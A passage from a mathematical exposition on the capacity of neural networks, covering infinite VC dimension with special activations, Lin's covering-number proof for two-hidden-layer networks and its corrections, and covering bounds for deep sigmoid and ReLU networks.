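For positive a and x, this has the same sign as sin(ax). We still need to show that the sign of sin(ax) can label the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(V−1) in every way, for any V. We choose binary digits b₁, …, b_V, let q be the number with binary expansion 0.b₁b₂…b_V1, and set a = 2πq. Multiplying q by 2^(i−1) moves the digit bᵢ to the first place after the point. Whole turns do not affect the sine, so sin(2^(i−1)a) is positive if bᵢ = 0 and negative if bᵢ = 1. The final digit 1 ensures that the sine is never exactly 0. For example, to give the points 1, 2, 4 the labels 1, 0, 1, we take the digits 0, 1, 0, so q = 5/16. The three angles are then 112.5°, 225° and 450°, and their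 sines are positive, negative and positive.

The bound for a single hidden layer still applies to s, since s is nondecreasing with values in [0, 1]. For two units, one input, output weights of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives ln N₁ ≤ 55 for any sample size. This is consistent with the infinite VC dimension because the patterns that make that dimension infinite are minute. In the example with three points and c = 0.05, the weighted sum at x = 4 is about 8 × 10^(−26). A cover at scale 0.1 does not resolve a number that small, but the output unit's value depends on its sign. A logistic unit in a second hidden layer would also respond to it if its incoming weights were of order 10^26.

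Anthony and Bartlett credit the first example of this kind to Sontag in 1992. The weights that produce any given labeling are also easy to find for Sontag's activation. Devroye and colleagues later gave an example with the same smooth convex-concave shape, but it used eight hidden units instead of two.

Pinkus and Maiorov (1999), in *Lower bounds for approximation by MLP neural networks*, proved that a network of fixed size with two hidden layers can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1]^d to any accuracy, given a suitably chosen sigmoidal activation that is analytic and strictly increasing. The network has 6d + 3 units in its second hidden layer, each with 3d first-layer units as inputs. Only the weights change with the target function and the accuracy.

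*Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) summarises the proof in two steps. For functions of one variable, some countable list of functions comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0, 1]. Pinkus and Maiorov build the activation by joining these functions together along the real line, so that a unit can select one of them by shifting its input. The step to d variables uses Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, by which every continuous function on [0, 1]^d has the form

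f(x) = Σᵢ g(λ₁χᵢ(x₁) + … + λ_dχᵢ(x_d)), i = 1, …, 2d + 1.

Here x₁, …, x_d are the separate inputs. The function g depends on f, but the constants λⱼ and the increasing functions χᵢ do not. The construction uses three units for each function of one variable, which gives the numbers 3d and 6d + 3 = 3(2d + 1).

Lin notes that such networks have infinite pseudo-dimension. Their uniform covering number also grows exponentially with the number of points m. For any m distinct points and any labeling of them by 0 and 1, some continuous function takes those values, and the network can approximate that function to within 0.1. The resulting patterns therefore have a wide margin, unlike those of s, which is why the covering number grows so quickly.

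With this activation, a limit on the output weights guarantees a finite cover for networks with one hidden layer but not for networks with two. Suppose a network has one input, and let φ be any continuous function from [0, 1] into the open interval (0, 1). Since σ is continuous and strictly increasing, φ(x) = σ(G(x)) for some continuous function G. Three first-layer units with unrestricted weights aᵢ can approximate G, so a single second-layer unit with output weight 1 can approximate φ. The large weights are now between the two hidden layers, so the limit on the output weights does not apply to them.

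Later work has made the activations simpler and the networks smaller. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) reduces the number of units to d in the first layer and 2d + 2 in the second, using a specially constructed smooth activation. *Approximation capability of two hidden layer feedforward neural networks with fixed weights* (2021) gives an algorithm for constructing an activation that a computer can evaluate. This activation is strictly increasing up to some point and stays as close as desired to an increasing function after that. Under this weaker condition, the bounds of the previous section can fail even for one hidden unit. *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (2016) shows that functions of the form c₀ + c₁σ(t − θ) can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1]. One unit with a strictly increasing activation could not do this, because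 its output would be monotone in t.

The approximation result needs the second hidden layer when there are two or more inputs. In that case, as *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* explains, networks with a single hidden layer of fixed width cannot approximate every continuous function, whatever continuous activation they use.

*Elementary superexpressive activations* also gives explicit formulas, including an increasing, bounded activation that equals 7 − 3/x + sin x/(πx²) for x > 1. The sine term is too small to stop the function from increasing, but large weights can magnify it, as with s. A proof for a simpler pair of activations shows how the weights store the target. The pair consists of the floor function and any function that is analytic but not polynomial on some interval. The network divides the input cube into N small cells and numbers them. One weight makes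 the analytic activation give the cells N values with no rational relation between them. Multiplying all N values by a suitable second weight then brings their fractional parts as close as required to any N numbers in [0, 1). After rescaling, these numbers serve as the target's values on the cells. Using more cells requires more precision in the two weights, but not more weights.

### Conditions that restore control

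In the failures above, the outer layer magnifies differences that a cover of the inner layer ignores. A limit on the outer layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, prevents this. Suppose every h in H has Lipschitz constant at most λ. If f* is the stand-in for f, and h* is a stand-in for h on the values of f*, then

|h(f(x)) − h*(f*(x))| ≤ λ|f(x) − f*(x)| + |h(f*(x)) − h*(f*(x))|.

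Combining a cover of F at scale ε with covers of H at scale ν therefore gives a cover of H∘F at scale λε + ν, whose size is at most the product of the two covering numbers. The functions 1/y, sin(1/y) and the step function do not satisfy the condition because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The logistic function has slope at most 1/4, so changing every first-layer output by at most η changes the output of a second-layer logistic unit with weights a₁, …, aₙ by at most (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)η/4. The weights aᵢ now need a limit, although the first-layer weights wᵢ can still be arbitrarily large. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani regard this as a real restriction on how classes can be combined. A layer of sigmoid units with unbounded weights has small covers, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant, so this argument does not bound the covering number when that layer is placed on top of another.

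If the activation has suitable algebraic structure, the VC dimension can be finite without a limit on the weights. When σ consists of finitely many polynomial pieces, the network's output for a fixed input is piecewise polynomial in the weights. A polynomial of limited degree can change sign only a limited number of times, whereas sin(ax) changes sign infinitely often as a grows. Anthony and Bartlett use this to bound the number of labelings, and a related argument for exponentials covers the logistic sigmoid. They also point out that a piecewise constant function with about 1/Δ pieces stays within Δ of any increasing activation with values in [0, 1]. Replacing s by such an approximation makes the VC dimension finite again, however small Δ is. The infinite VC dimension therefore depends on the exact function s, and we can infer little about it from how close s is to the logistic sigmoid.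 *Elementary superexpressive activations* likewise finds that, for most practical activations that involve no periodic function, a network of fixed size cannot approximate every continuous function.

Periodic activations can still be allowed if the inputs are restricted. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies networks that add m integers modulo p, where the inputs count how often each number from 0 to p − 1 occurs. Two sine units can do this exactly for any fixed m, while a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) hidden units. On unbounded integer inputs, sine networks of constant size have infinite VC dimension, by the same binary-digit argument as above. But here the counts cannot exceed m, and Huang and Li show that under this limit, a sample size proportional to p, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for a constant-width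 sine network that fits its training data to generalize.

For sigmoid layers with unbounded weights, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani propose adding a little Gaussian noise between layers, which blurs small differences before the next layer magnifies them.

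## Decoupling two hidden layers: the covering-number proof step by step

Lin uses a Lipschitz condition on the outer layer to bound a class of networks with two hidden layers. The first hidden layer consists of threshold units and the second of sigmoid units. The inputs lie in [0, 1]^d, and the second layer has q = n^d units, where n is any whole number. Each of these outer units reads 2d threshold units of its own, two for each input coordinate:

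g(x) = c₁σ(u₁(x)) + … + c_qσ(u_q(x)),

uⱼ(x) = bⱼ + Σ_ℓ [ αⱼ_ℓ step(x_ℓ + βⱼ_ℓ) + α′ⱼ_ℓ step(x_ℓ + γⱼ_ℓ) ], ℓ = 1, …, d.

Here step(t) is 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 for t < 0, and σ is a nondecreasing sigmoidal function with a finite Lipschitz constant λ. The output weights cⱼ are at most Γ in absolute value, the biases bⱼ at most B, and the inner weights α and α′ at most A. The thresholds β and γ can be any real numbers. We call this class Φ. Each outer unit has one output weight, one bias, 2d inner weights and 2d thresholds, so the network has W = q(4d + 2) parameters.

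### Detecting a small cube

Cutting each side of [0, 1]^d into n equal parts gives n^d small cubes, and Lin's network has one outer unit for each. The unit detects whether the input lies in its cube. In the plane, a point lies in a square if it satisfies four conditions, one for each side. A cube in d dimensions has 2d such conditions, and one threshold unit can test each of them. An input inside the cube meets all 2d conditions, while an input outside it fails at least one. The quantity

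2K · (number of conditions met − 2d + 1/2)

is therefore K inside the cube and at most −K outside. For large K, σ turns these values into outputs close to 1 and 0. With the logistic sigmoid and K = 10, the output is within 0.00005 of the ideal value everywhere.

Lin's formula for this detector uses threshold units that switch off as x_ℓ increases, but the units in Φ only switch on. We can fix this by giving the unit at the upper end of each interval the weight −2K instead of 2K and setting the bias to −K(2d − 1). The detector then responds to every point of the cube except those on its upper faces. This helps because closed cubes share faces, and up to 2^d detectors would respond at a shared corner. For cubes at the upper boundary of [0, 1]^d, we move the upper threshold past 1 to include that boundary. Lin's theorem on learning rates requires only B ≥ 2d, and B = 2d is too small for this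 bias, but the bounds depend on B only through its logarithm.

One hidden layer of threshold units cannot detect a cube when d is 2 or more, as Chui, Li and Mhaskar (1994), in *Neural networks for localized approximation*, proved. A short argument comes from Kůrková (1994), in *Approximation of Functions by Perceptron Networks with Bounded Number of Hidden Units*. Suppose that

f(x) = c₀ + w₁ step(v₁·x + t₁) + … + w_k step(v_k·x + t_k)

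equals 1 on a square and 0 outside it. Let p be a corner of the square, and compare a point x near p with its mirror image 2p − x on the other side of p. A unit whose boundary line passes through p is on at exactly one of the two points, provided that x is not on the line. Every other unit has the same value at both points if x is close enough to p. So f(x) + f(2p − x) has the same value for all such x. But if x is inside the square, its mirror image is outside and the sum is 1. If x lies just across one of the two sides that meet at p, its mirror image lies just across the other, and the sum is 0. This is a contradiction. The same argument works at a corner of a cube in any higher dimension. In one dimension it finds no contradiction, and step(x − a) − step(x − b) does detect the interval from a to b.

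Kůrková also proves that the functions computed by at most k threshold units form a closed set when distance is an average over the input space. The error in approximating the square therefore cannot fall below some positive value that depends on k, however large the weights are. Logistic units lack this property, since two of them with large output weights of opposite sign can come as close as desired to the derivative of the logistic function, which no two logistic units compute exactly.

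A network with threshold units in both hidden layers can detect exactly whether an input lies in a given cube. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) constructs such a network with 2(d + 1)²M weights to compute any function that is constant on each of M disjoint cubes and 0 elsewhere. For d = 10, that is 242 weights per cube, compared with 42 parameters in Lin's network, where each threshold unit takes a single coordinate as input. Lin advises against thresholds in the second layer because the covering proof requires σ to have a finite Lipschitz constant.

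To approximate a function f, we set the output weight of each detector to the value of f at some point of its cube. If |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c‖x − x′‖^r with 0 < r ≤ 1, and each detector is within δ of its ideal output, the error is at most

c(√d/n)^r + qδ · max|f|.

Lin prints √2 instead of √d, but √2 is correct only for d ≤ 2. For the logistic sigmoid, δ falls exponentially with K, so K needs to grow only like ln q to keep the second term small.

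If f changes only within a few cubes, only the detectors for those cubes need new output weights. Chui and colleagues call this property localized approximation. It also means that a function that is zero on most of the input space needs few nonzero output weights. If f is 0 outside s of the N^d cubes of side 1/N, and n ≥ 4N, then at most s(n/N + 2)^d detectors need a nonzero output weight. With d = 2, N = 10, s = 1 and n = 40, that is 36 of the 1,600 detectors.

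### The covering proof

Lin's Proposition 3 bounds the covering number of Φ by

ln N(ε) ≤ 4dq · ln ln( 3e(2d + 1)qΓλA/ε ) + q · ln( 4B(24e²)^(2d) (2d + 1)^(6d) (qΓ)^(6d+2) λ^(6d+1) A^(6d) / ε^(6d+2) ).

As ε shrinks, the main term is q(6d + 2) ln(1/ε). Lin states this for the sup norm, but we show below that it is false in that norm. We therefore measure distance by the average gap over m sample points and follow Lin's steps with corrected constants. We need to find how accurately to approximate each parameter so that the network's output changes by at most ε in this distance.

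1. The network is a sum of q terms cσ(u), so by the sum rule each term can have an error of ε/q.
2. We apply the product rule to cσ(u), where |c| ≤ Γ and σ lies between 0 and 1, and give half of the allowance to each factor. The weight c can be off by ε/(2q), and σ(u) by ε/(2qΓ).
3. At every sample point, σ(u) and σ(u*) differ by at most λ|u − u*|. If a set of functions u* covers the inner sums u at scale ε/(2qΓλ), the functions σ(u*) therefore cover the functions σ(u) at the scale required in step 2.
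4. The inner sum has 2d + 1 terms, the bias and 2d weighted threshold units. By the sum rule again, each can have an error of η = ε/(2(2d + 1)qΓλ).
5. We apply the product rule to α step(x_ℓ + β), where |α| ≤ A. The weight α can be off by η/2, and the threshold unit by η/(2A).
6. It remains to cover a single threshold unit. On any sample, at most 1/ε + 1 step functions cover all step functions at scale ε, as we saw in the first section, and this is at most 2/ε when ε ≤ 1.

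Step 3 separates the two hidden layers. Once σ is gone, u is an ordinary sum of first-layer units, so the single-layer rules apply to it. Guo, Shi and Lin (2019), in *Realizing data features by deep nets*, say this kind of proof is simple because the network has a tree structure, in which each outer unit has its own inputs.

The table gives the resulting covers for one outer unit, assuming that each allowed error is at most the range of the quantity it applies to.

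| Parameter | Number per outer unit | Allowed error | Size of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight | 1 | ε/(2q) | 4qΓ/ε |
| Bias | 1 | η | 2B/η |
| Inner weight | 2d | η/2 | 4A/η |
| Threshold | 2d | η/(2A) | 4A/η |

Multiplying the sizes for all q outer units gives

ln N₁(ε, m) ≤ q · [ ln(4qΓ/ε) + ln(2B/η) + 4d ln(4A/η) ].

Each of the 4d + 2 parameters contributes one factor of 1/ε, because η is proportional to ε. Lin's proof covers threshold units through a VC dimension bound of 2, so each of the 2d thresholds contributes two factors instead of one, and the exponent becomes 6d + 2. The VC bound Lin uses also has an extra logarithm inside the power, which produces the ln ln term.

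The exact dimension is 1, because no two of the functions x_ℓ + β cross. Lin gets a bound of 2 by treating these functions as part of a one-dimensional vector space. No such space contains them all, since x_ℓ and x_ℓ + 1 are linearly independent, but the bound is still true.

For example, let d = 2 and n = 10, which gives the network 100 outer units and 1,000 parameters. Let σ be the logistic sigmoid, with λ = 1/4, and let Γ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Detectors with K = 10 need A = 20 and B = 30. The error allowance is 0.001 for each outer term, 0.0005 for σ(u), 0.002 for u, and 0.0004 for each term of u. The inner weight can be off by 0.0002. The threshold unit can be wrong on only one sample point in 100,000, because its error is multiplied by a weight of up to 20. A cover of the thresholds this fine has up to 200,000 members, but the logarithm of that number is only 12.2. In total, ln N₁ is at most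 about 11,800, or 11.8 per parameter.

Lin's printed formula gives about 18,000 for the same network, but it contains two errors. The last line of the proof omits a factor of 2d + 1, and both uses of the product rule give each factor the full allowance instead of half. The resulting cover has a radius of up to 3ε. Correcting both errors raises the result to about 19,700.

### Does the second layer add complexity?

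Lin concludes that adding a layer with bounded parameters does not enlarge the covering number. To test this, we compare networks with the same number of parameters. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 250 sigmoid units has 1,001 parameters. For Γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the single-layer bound with the exact pseudo-dimension gives ln N₁ ≤ 10,600, compared with 11,800 for Lin's network. Both bounds are the number of parameters times a logarithm.

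The comparison depends on the sparse connections between the hidden layers. Lin's network has 400 threshold units in this example, and each outer unit reads only four of them. If every outer unit read all 400, there would be 40,000 inner weights instead of 400, and the total number of parameters would rise by a factor of about 40, to 40,600. The bound from the same proof would grow by at least that factor. Under this proof, then, a second layer adds little to the bound only if it adds few parameters.

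The weights must also stay moderate, because the bound contains ln A. If A grew exponentially with n, the bound would gain a factor of order n. Lin excludes this case, and the detectors do not need weights that large.

Two similar upper bounds do not prove that the classes have similar covering numbers, since either bound could be loose. For Lin's class, a volume argument gives a simple lower bound. Take a sample with equally many points in each of the q cubes, fix the detectors, and let only the output weights vary. If we ignore the small errors of the detectors, the distance between two such networks is the average of |cⱼ − c′ⱼ|. The weight vectors within ε of a given one then fill a volume of (2qε)^q/q!, which is at most (2eε)^q. The whole set of weight vectors has volume (2Γ)^q, so a cover needs at least (Γ/(eε))^q members, and

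ln N₁ ≥ q ln(Γ/(eε)).

For fixed d and ε, the covering number of Lin's class therefore grows exponentially with q, and the upper bound is of the right order up to a logarithm. The constants are far apart, however, with a lower bound of about 130 and an upper bound of 11,800 in the example. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* gives much tighter bounds for ReLU networks with bounded weights. Its lower and upper bounds agree up to a constant factor for both fully connected and sparse networks. It also notes that the earlier literature seems to contain no lower bounds on covering numbers.

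Guo and colleagues call a limit on all the parameters necessary. They cite networks with two hidden layers and finitely many parameters that can approximate every continuous function, like those of Pinkus and Maiorov. Those networks need first-layer units whose outputs vary continuously. The first layer in Lin's class has only the outputs 0 and 1, so we can use the composition bound for finite-valued inner classes from the previous section instead of step 3. On m sample points, one threshold unit gives at most m + 1 labelings, and the 2d threshold units of an outer unit give at most (m + 1)^(2d) combinations. For each combination, σ(u) is a single sigmoid unit with 2d inputs, which has pseudo-dimension at most 2d + 1 whatever its weights. Haussler's bound then gives

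ln N₁(ε, m) ≤ q · [ ln(4qΓ/ε) + 2d ln(m + 1) + ln(e(2d + 2)) + (2d + 1) ln(4eqΓ/ε) ].

The bound no longer contains the limits A and B or the Lipschitz constant λ, and σ can be any nondecreasing function with values in [0, 1], even a step function. Only the output weights in this class need a limit. For the example network and a million sample points, the bound is about 11,300, slightly less than before. The Lipschitz proof gives a bound that does not depend on m, and it also works for first layers with continuous outputs, where counting labelings fails.

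### The error in the sup norm

Steps 1 to 5 are valid in the sup norm, but step 6 is not. Lin uses the VC dimension of the threshold units to cover them in the average norm, then transfers the result to the sup norm by the reversed inequality mentioned earlier. The transfer fails because step functions have small covers in the average norm but no finite cover in the sup norm.

The sup-norm statement itself is false, because Φ has no finite sup-norm cover at small scales. To show this, we set one output weight to Γ and the others to 0, and let the outer unit with weight Γ use a single threshold unit with inner weight A and bias −A/2, assuming B ≥ A/2. With the logistic sigmoid, the network's output jumps by Γ tanh(A/4) at the threshold. For Γ = 1 and A = 20, the jump is 0.9999. As with single step functions, no finite set of functions covers these networks at scale 0.1, where Proposition 3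 gives a finite bound. Lin defines the covering number within the space of continuous functions, which does not contain these networks.

The proof holds in the average norm over a sample. Steps 1 to 5 use inequalities that hold at each input, so they also hold after averaging over the sample. The approximating functions σ(u*) and the steps in the cover have values in [0, 1], as the product rule requires. Step 6 already uses a cover in this norm.

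For thresholds alone, Rakhlin (2020) gives a proof in *Mathematical Statistics* that does not need a cover chosen from the sample. The proof places N thresholds at evenly spaced quantiles of the input distribution, so an input falls between any given pair of neighbouring thresholds with probability 1/(N + 1). Any other step function lies between the step functions of two neighbours, and its error can exceed theirs only slightly. This bounds the expected largest gap for step functions at order √((ln m)/m), the same order Rakhlin obtains by comparing two samples.

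Lin's generalisation argument uses the sup-norm covering number in a union bound. To use the repaired result, we need the two-sample argument instead, which changes the constants.

These objections concern the preprint of Lin's paper. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, online in September 2018 and in the May 2019 issue. Its abstract repeats the claim that depth does not essentially enlarge the capacity, without specifying a norm. In their later paper, Guo and colleagues define covering numbers by the average gap over the whole input cube.

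To get a cover in the sup norm, we can replace each step with a ramp that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a short interval of length w. Moving a ramp by a distance t changes its value by at most t/w at any input, so a finite grid of thresholds is enough, and its size grows like 1/w. In the example, w = 0.001 raises the logarithm of the cover size for each threshold from 12.2 to about 17.7, and the bound on ln N from 11,800 to about 14,000. The detectors become unreliable only on strips next to the boundaries between cubes, and these strips make up less than 2% of the square. With ramps, the units in both hidden layers have finite Lipschitz constants, so we can pass approximation errors through either layer as in step 3.

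## Covering networks of any depth when the weights are bounded

Lin's proof starts at the output and divides the allowed error among the terms of a sum. For a network with many layers, it is easier to start at the input. We change every weight and bias slightly and follow the resulting error forward to the output. If that error stays small, the networks whose parameters are rounded to a grid form a cover.

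Let the network have L layers, counting the output layer, with at most k units in each layer and at most k inputs, each in [0, 1]. Each unit receives inputs only from the previous layer. The activation σ has values in [0, 1] and Lipschitz constant C. The absolute values of the weights into any unit sum to at most V, and no bias exceeds V in absolute value.

### Following the error forward

Take a second network with the same architecture, where each parameter differs from the corresponding parameter of the first by at most δ. Let e_l be the largest difference between the outputs of corresponding units in layer l, over all units in the layer and all inputs to the network. Both networks receive the same input, so e₀ = 0.

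A unit in layer l computes σ(w·y + θ) in the first network and σ(w*·y* + θ*) in the second, where y and y* are the outputs of layer l − 1. The values inside σ differ by

w·(y − y*) + (w − w*)·y* + (θ − θ*).

The first term is at most V·e_(l−1), because the absolute weights sum to at most V and no coordinate of y − y* exceeds e_(l−1). The second is at most kδ, because y* has at most k coordinates, all in [0, 1]. The third is at most δ. Applying σ stretches the difference by at most a factor of C, so

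e_l ≤ C(V·e_(l−1) + (k + 1)δ).

A layer therefore passes on the error it receives, enlarged by a factor of at most CV, and adds a new error of at most C(k + 1)δ. Starting from e₀ = 0, we get

e_L ≤ C(k + 1)δ · A, where A = 1 + CV + (CV)² + … + (CV)^(L−1).

The output error is at most ε if we choose δ = ε/(C(k + 1)A). Each parameter lies in [−V, V], and about V/δ grid values at a spacing of 2δ bring it within δ of one of them. The rounded weights need not satisfy the limit V themselves, since the argument uses that limit only for the first network. With W parameters,

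ln N(ε) ≤ W · ln( CV(k + 1)A/ε ).

When CV is greater than 1, A is less than (CV)^L/(CV − 1), and the bound becomes

ln N(ε) ≤ W · [ ln(1/ε) + L ln(CV) + ln( CV(k + 1)/(CV − 1) ) ].

The error estimate holds for all inputs at once, so this is a cover in the sup norm. We can use it with Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, without a second sample.

For example, logistic units have C = 1/4. If V = 20, k = 100, L = 5 and ε = 0.01, then CV = 5 and A = 781, so δ is about 5 × 10^(−7). Each parameter needs about 39 million grid values, and the logarithm of that number is 17.5. The term ln(1/ε) contributes 4.6 of this, the depth term L ln(CV) contributes 8.0, and the remaining 4.8 comes mostly from the width. With 10 inputs the network has 31,501 parameters, so ln N is at most about 551,000. By the sup-norm bound of the first section, about 109 million examples, or about 3,500 per parameter,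 are then enough to keep the training and expected errors of every network in the class within 0.1 of each other, with probability 0.99.

At a fixed width, W grows in proportion to L, so the term W·L·ln(CV) grows like L². Increasing the example network from 5 layers to 10 raises W to 82,001 and the logarithm per parameter to 25.5, which makes the bound on ln N 3.8 times as large.

The grid is finer than it needs to be in the later layers. An error in the first layer can grow by a factor of 625 before it reaches the output, while an error in the last layer does not grow. If we let each layer cause an output error of ε/L and choose its grid accordingly, the bound for the five-layer network falls from 551,000 to 496,000.

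Using the limit on the weights lowers the bound more. The grid includes networks in which all 100 weights into a unit are close to 20, but the class requires their absolute values to sum to at most 20. The weight vectors that satisfy this fill a fraction 1/100! of the cube [−20, 20]^100. Keeping only the grid points near them removes ln(100!), or about 364, from the bound for each unit with 100 inputs. For the whole network, this lowers the original bound of 551,000 to about 440,000.

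### Networks with CV below 1

If CV is less than 1, the sum A stays below 1/(1 − CV) however many layers the network has. Each layer shrinks the error it receives, so errors from early layers have almost disappeared at the output. With V = 2, for instance, CV is 1/2 and A is less than 2. At ε = 0.01 and k = 100, the bound is then about 9.2 per parameter at any depth.

Even this is far too high for deep networks of this kind, because they hardly depend on their input. Replacing every input by 1/2 changes each input by at most 1/2, and therefore changes the output by at most (CV)^L/2. With CV = 1/2 and seven layers, that is about 0.004, so every network in the class is almost constant, and fewer than 100 constant functions cover the class at scale 0.01.

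Logistic units have CV < 1 only if V < 4. Lin's cube detectors are well outside this range. In the two-input example, each outer unit has four inner weights of size 20, so V = 80 and CV = 20. A network whose output changes sharply with its input needs CV > 1 in at least some layers, and the bound then includes the depth term.

### Unlimited weights in the first layer

The first layer receives no error from below, so its weights do not contribute to the factor CV and matter only because the grid has to span their range. In Theorem 14.5 of their book, Anthony and Bartlett remove the limit on that range too, by covering the first-layer units through their pseudo-dimension.

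In the theorem, all units have values in [−b, b]. First-layer units can have any nondecreasing activation and arbitrarily large weights. In all later layers, the activation has Lipschitz constant C and the absolute weights into a unit sum to at most V, with CV > 1. Biases count as weights from a unit with constant output. When distance is the largest gap over m sample points, the covering number is at most

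( 4embW(CV)^L / (ε(CV − 1)) )^W.

The proof splits the network after the first layer. Together, the later layers have Lipschitz constant at most (CV)^(L−1), so covering the first layer at scale ε/(2(CV)^(L−1)) causes an output error of at most ε/2. Covering the later weights with a grid adds at most another ε/2. The cover of the later layers must work for every possible output of the first layer, so it must be a sup-norm cover. This is why those layers need bounded weights and a Lipschitz activation.

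For the example network and a million sample points, with b = 1, the theorem gives 37.8 per parameter, about twice what the grid gives. Two things account for most of the difference. The logarithm of m adds 13.8. The proof also allows for up to W weights into a single unit, when k + 1 would be enough, and this adds another 5.7.

We can avoid the dependence on m by measuring average gaps. Let e_l now be the largest average gap over the sample among the units in layer l. The average of |w·(y − y*)| is still at most V·e_(l−1), so the recursion does not change. Haussler's bound limits the size of the cover for each first-layer unit at any scale, whatever the sample size. If we give half of the allowed error to the first layer and half to the rest, ln N₁ for the example network is at most about 519,000. This is slightly less than the 551,000 from the uniform grid, even though the first-layer weights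 are now unbounded and the first-layer units can be step functions.

Anthony and Bartlett also show that the fat-shattering dimension of these networks at scale ε is at most

16W · [ L ln(CV) + 2 ln(32W) + ln( b/(ε(CV − 1)) ) ].

A network with two hidden units and their activation s has infinite VC dimension. The bound still applies to s because that construction needs large weights only in the first layer, where the theorem allows them.

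Guo and colleagues extend Lin's argument to any number of layers by covering each layer's weight matrix and bias vector, with the same bound on all entries. They let each matrix have a fixed structure and count only its free parameters. The recursion above also allows this, because removing connections or forcing several weights to be equal reduces the number of grid points and cannot increase the error. Guo and colleagues conclude that deep networks can represent features such as rotation invariance or a hierarchical structure better than shallow ones without needing more capacity. They find essentially no advantage in depth when the only feature is the smoothness of the function. The claim about capacity is reasonable for networks with equal numbers of parameters, provided that L ln(CV) stays small. If the depth or the logarithm of the weights grows quickly with the size of the network,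 the bound grows faster than the parameter count.

Recent constructions with smooth activations control the weights for this reason. In *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) approximate functions of d inputs with smoothness s, which for whole-number s means that derivatives up to order s are bounded. Their networks have six layers at every accuracy ε and can use the logistic sigmoid as the activation. The width is of order ε^(−d/(2s)), and the largest weight grows no faster than a power of 1/ε. Since the covering bound depends on the weights through a logarithm, ln N is of order ε^(−d/s) ln(1/ε) for these networks. Older constructions achieved the same accuracy with fewer layers, but Liu and colleagues point out that these constructions did not explicitly control the weights, which were often extremely large.

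The exponent of 1/ε can be large. For d = s = 2 it is 6.5, so at ε = 0.01 the weights may be of order 10^13. If we ignore constant factors and use a width of 10, V is about 10^14 and the depth term L ln(CV) is 185 per parameter, more than ten times the total in the example above. A polynomial limit on the weights is enough to give the right order of growth, but the numerical bounds remain large.

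Sigmoid units suit some uses better than ReLU units do. In *Optimality and Adaptivity of Deep Neural Features for Instrumental Variable Regression*, Kim, Meunier and colleagues (2025) analyse a method in which one network learns to predict the output of another. That output has to be smooth to be a good target, so they use smooth activations. They measure both classes of networks in the sup norm, where finite covers require bounded weights.

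### How tight the bound is for ReLU networks

ReLU units have C = 1 but no upper limit on their outputs, so the recursion needs a correction. Suppose that no weight or bias exceeds B in absolute value, with B ≥ 1. The outputs of layer l can then be as large as ((k + 1)B)^l, and changing a weight by δ in the next layer causes an error in proportion to these outputs. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, by Ou and Bölcskei, uses the resulting estimate

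e_L ≤ L(k + 1)^L B^(L−1) δ.

Rounding the weights to a grid gives, for ε < 1/2,

ln N(ε) ≤ 30k²L · ln( (k + 1)^L B^L/ε ).

A fully connected network has on the order of k²L parameters, so this bound has the same form as the one for sigmoid networks, with (k + 1)B in place of CV.

The paper also proves a lower bound on ln N(ε) for widths and depths of at least 60, which is the same expression with about 1.1 × 10^(−8) in place of 30. Both bounds hold in the sup norm and in the average norm over the input cube. The upper bound therefore grows correctly with width, depth, weight limit and accuracy, including the term proportional to k²L² ln((k + 1)B), and a better proof could not remove the factor L. The bounds leave the numerical value of ln N(ε) very uncertain, because their constants differ by a factor of almost three billion. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to keep the proof simple and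 note that they could be improved.

The lower bound comes from continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable. About half of the layers can produce any such function with roughly k²L/24,000 evenly spaced breakpoints, as long as its values are small. The other half multiply the function by a factor that grows exponentially with L. Among functions with n breakpoints and heights up to E, we can choose about (E/(4εn))^n that are all more than ε apart on average. The logarithm of this number is about n·ln(E/(4εn)). Since n is proportional to k²L and ln E grows like L ln(kB), the bound has a second factor of L.

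This argument applies only when outputs can grow without limit. The outputs of sigmoid networks stay in [0, 1], so the argument does not prove that the depth term is necessary for them.

The two-sided bound also determines how precisely a computer must store the weights to approximate every network in the class. With k = 100, L = 60, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, each weight on the grid has 413 binary digits after the point. Ou and Bölcskei prove that any finite set of weight values that achieves the same accuracy needs at least as many bits per weight, up to a constant factor. Computers usually store network weights with 32 bits or fewer. The requirement is so much higher here because it must cover the worst networks in the class, in which every layer amplifies rounding errors as much as possible.

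A similar limit applies to compression. If smaller networks of width k′ and depth L′ can represent every network in the class exactly, then k′²L′ must be at least a constant multiple of k²L. Approximating the networks to within ε might take fewer parameters, but only if the weights grow exponentially.

### Savings from symmetries

The grid includes many functions more than once, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of n units has n! orderings, and a cover needs only one of them.

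Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, keeps the ordering in which the biases decrease. The parameter settings with decreasing biases fill a fraction 1/n! of the total volume. For hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … units, this leads to

N(ε) ≤ (M/ε)^W / (n₁! · n₂! · …),

where M depends on the depth, the widths, the limit on the weights and the Lipschitz constants. The activation only has to have a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded intervals, so the result covers logistic units as well as ReLU units.

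For a single hidden layer of 128 units, the divisor is about 4 × 10^215, which Shen compares with an estimate of 10^82 atoms in the known universe. But the sample size depends on ln N, and ln(128!) is only 496. The five-layer example has four hidden layers of 100 units, so reordering lowers the bound by 4 ln(100!), or about 1,455. This is 0.3% of the original bound of 551,000, and much less than the 111,000 we removed by discarding grid points that violate the limit V.

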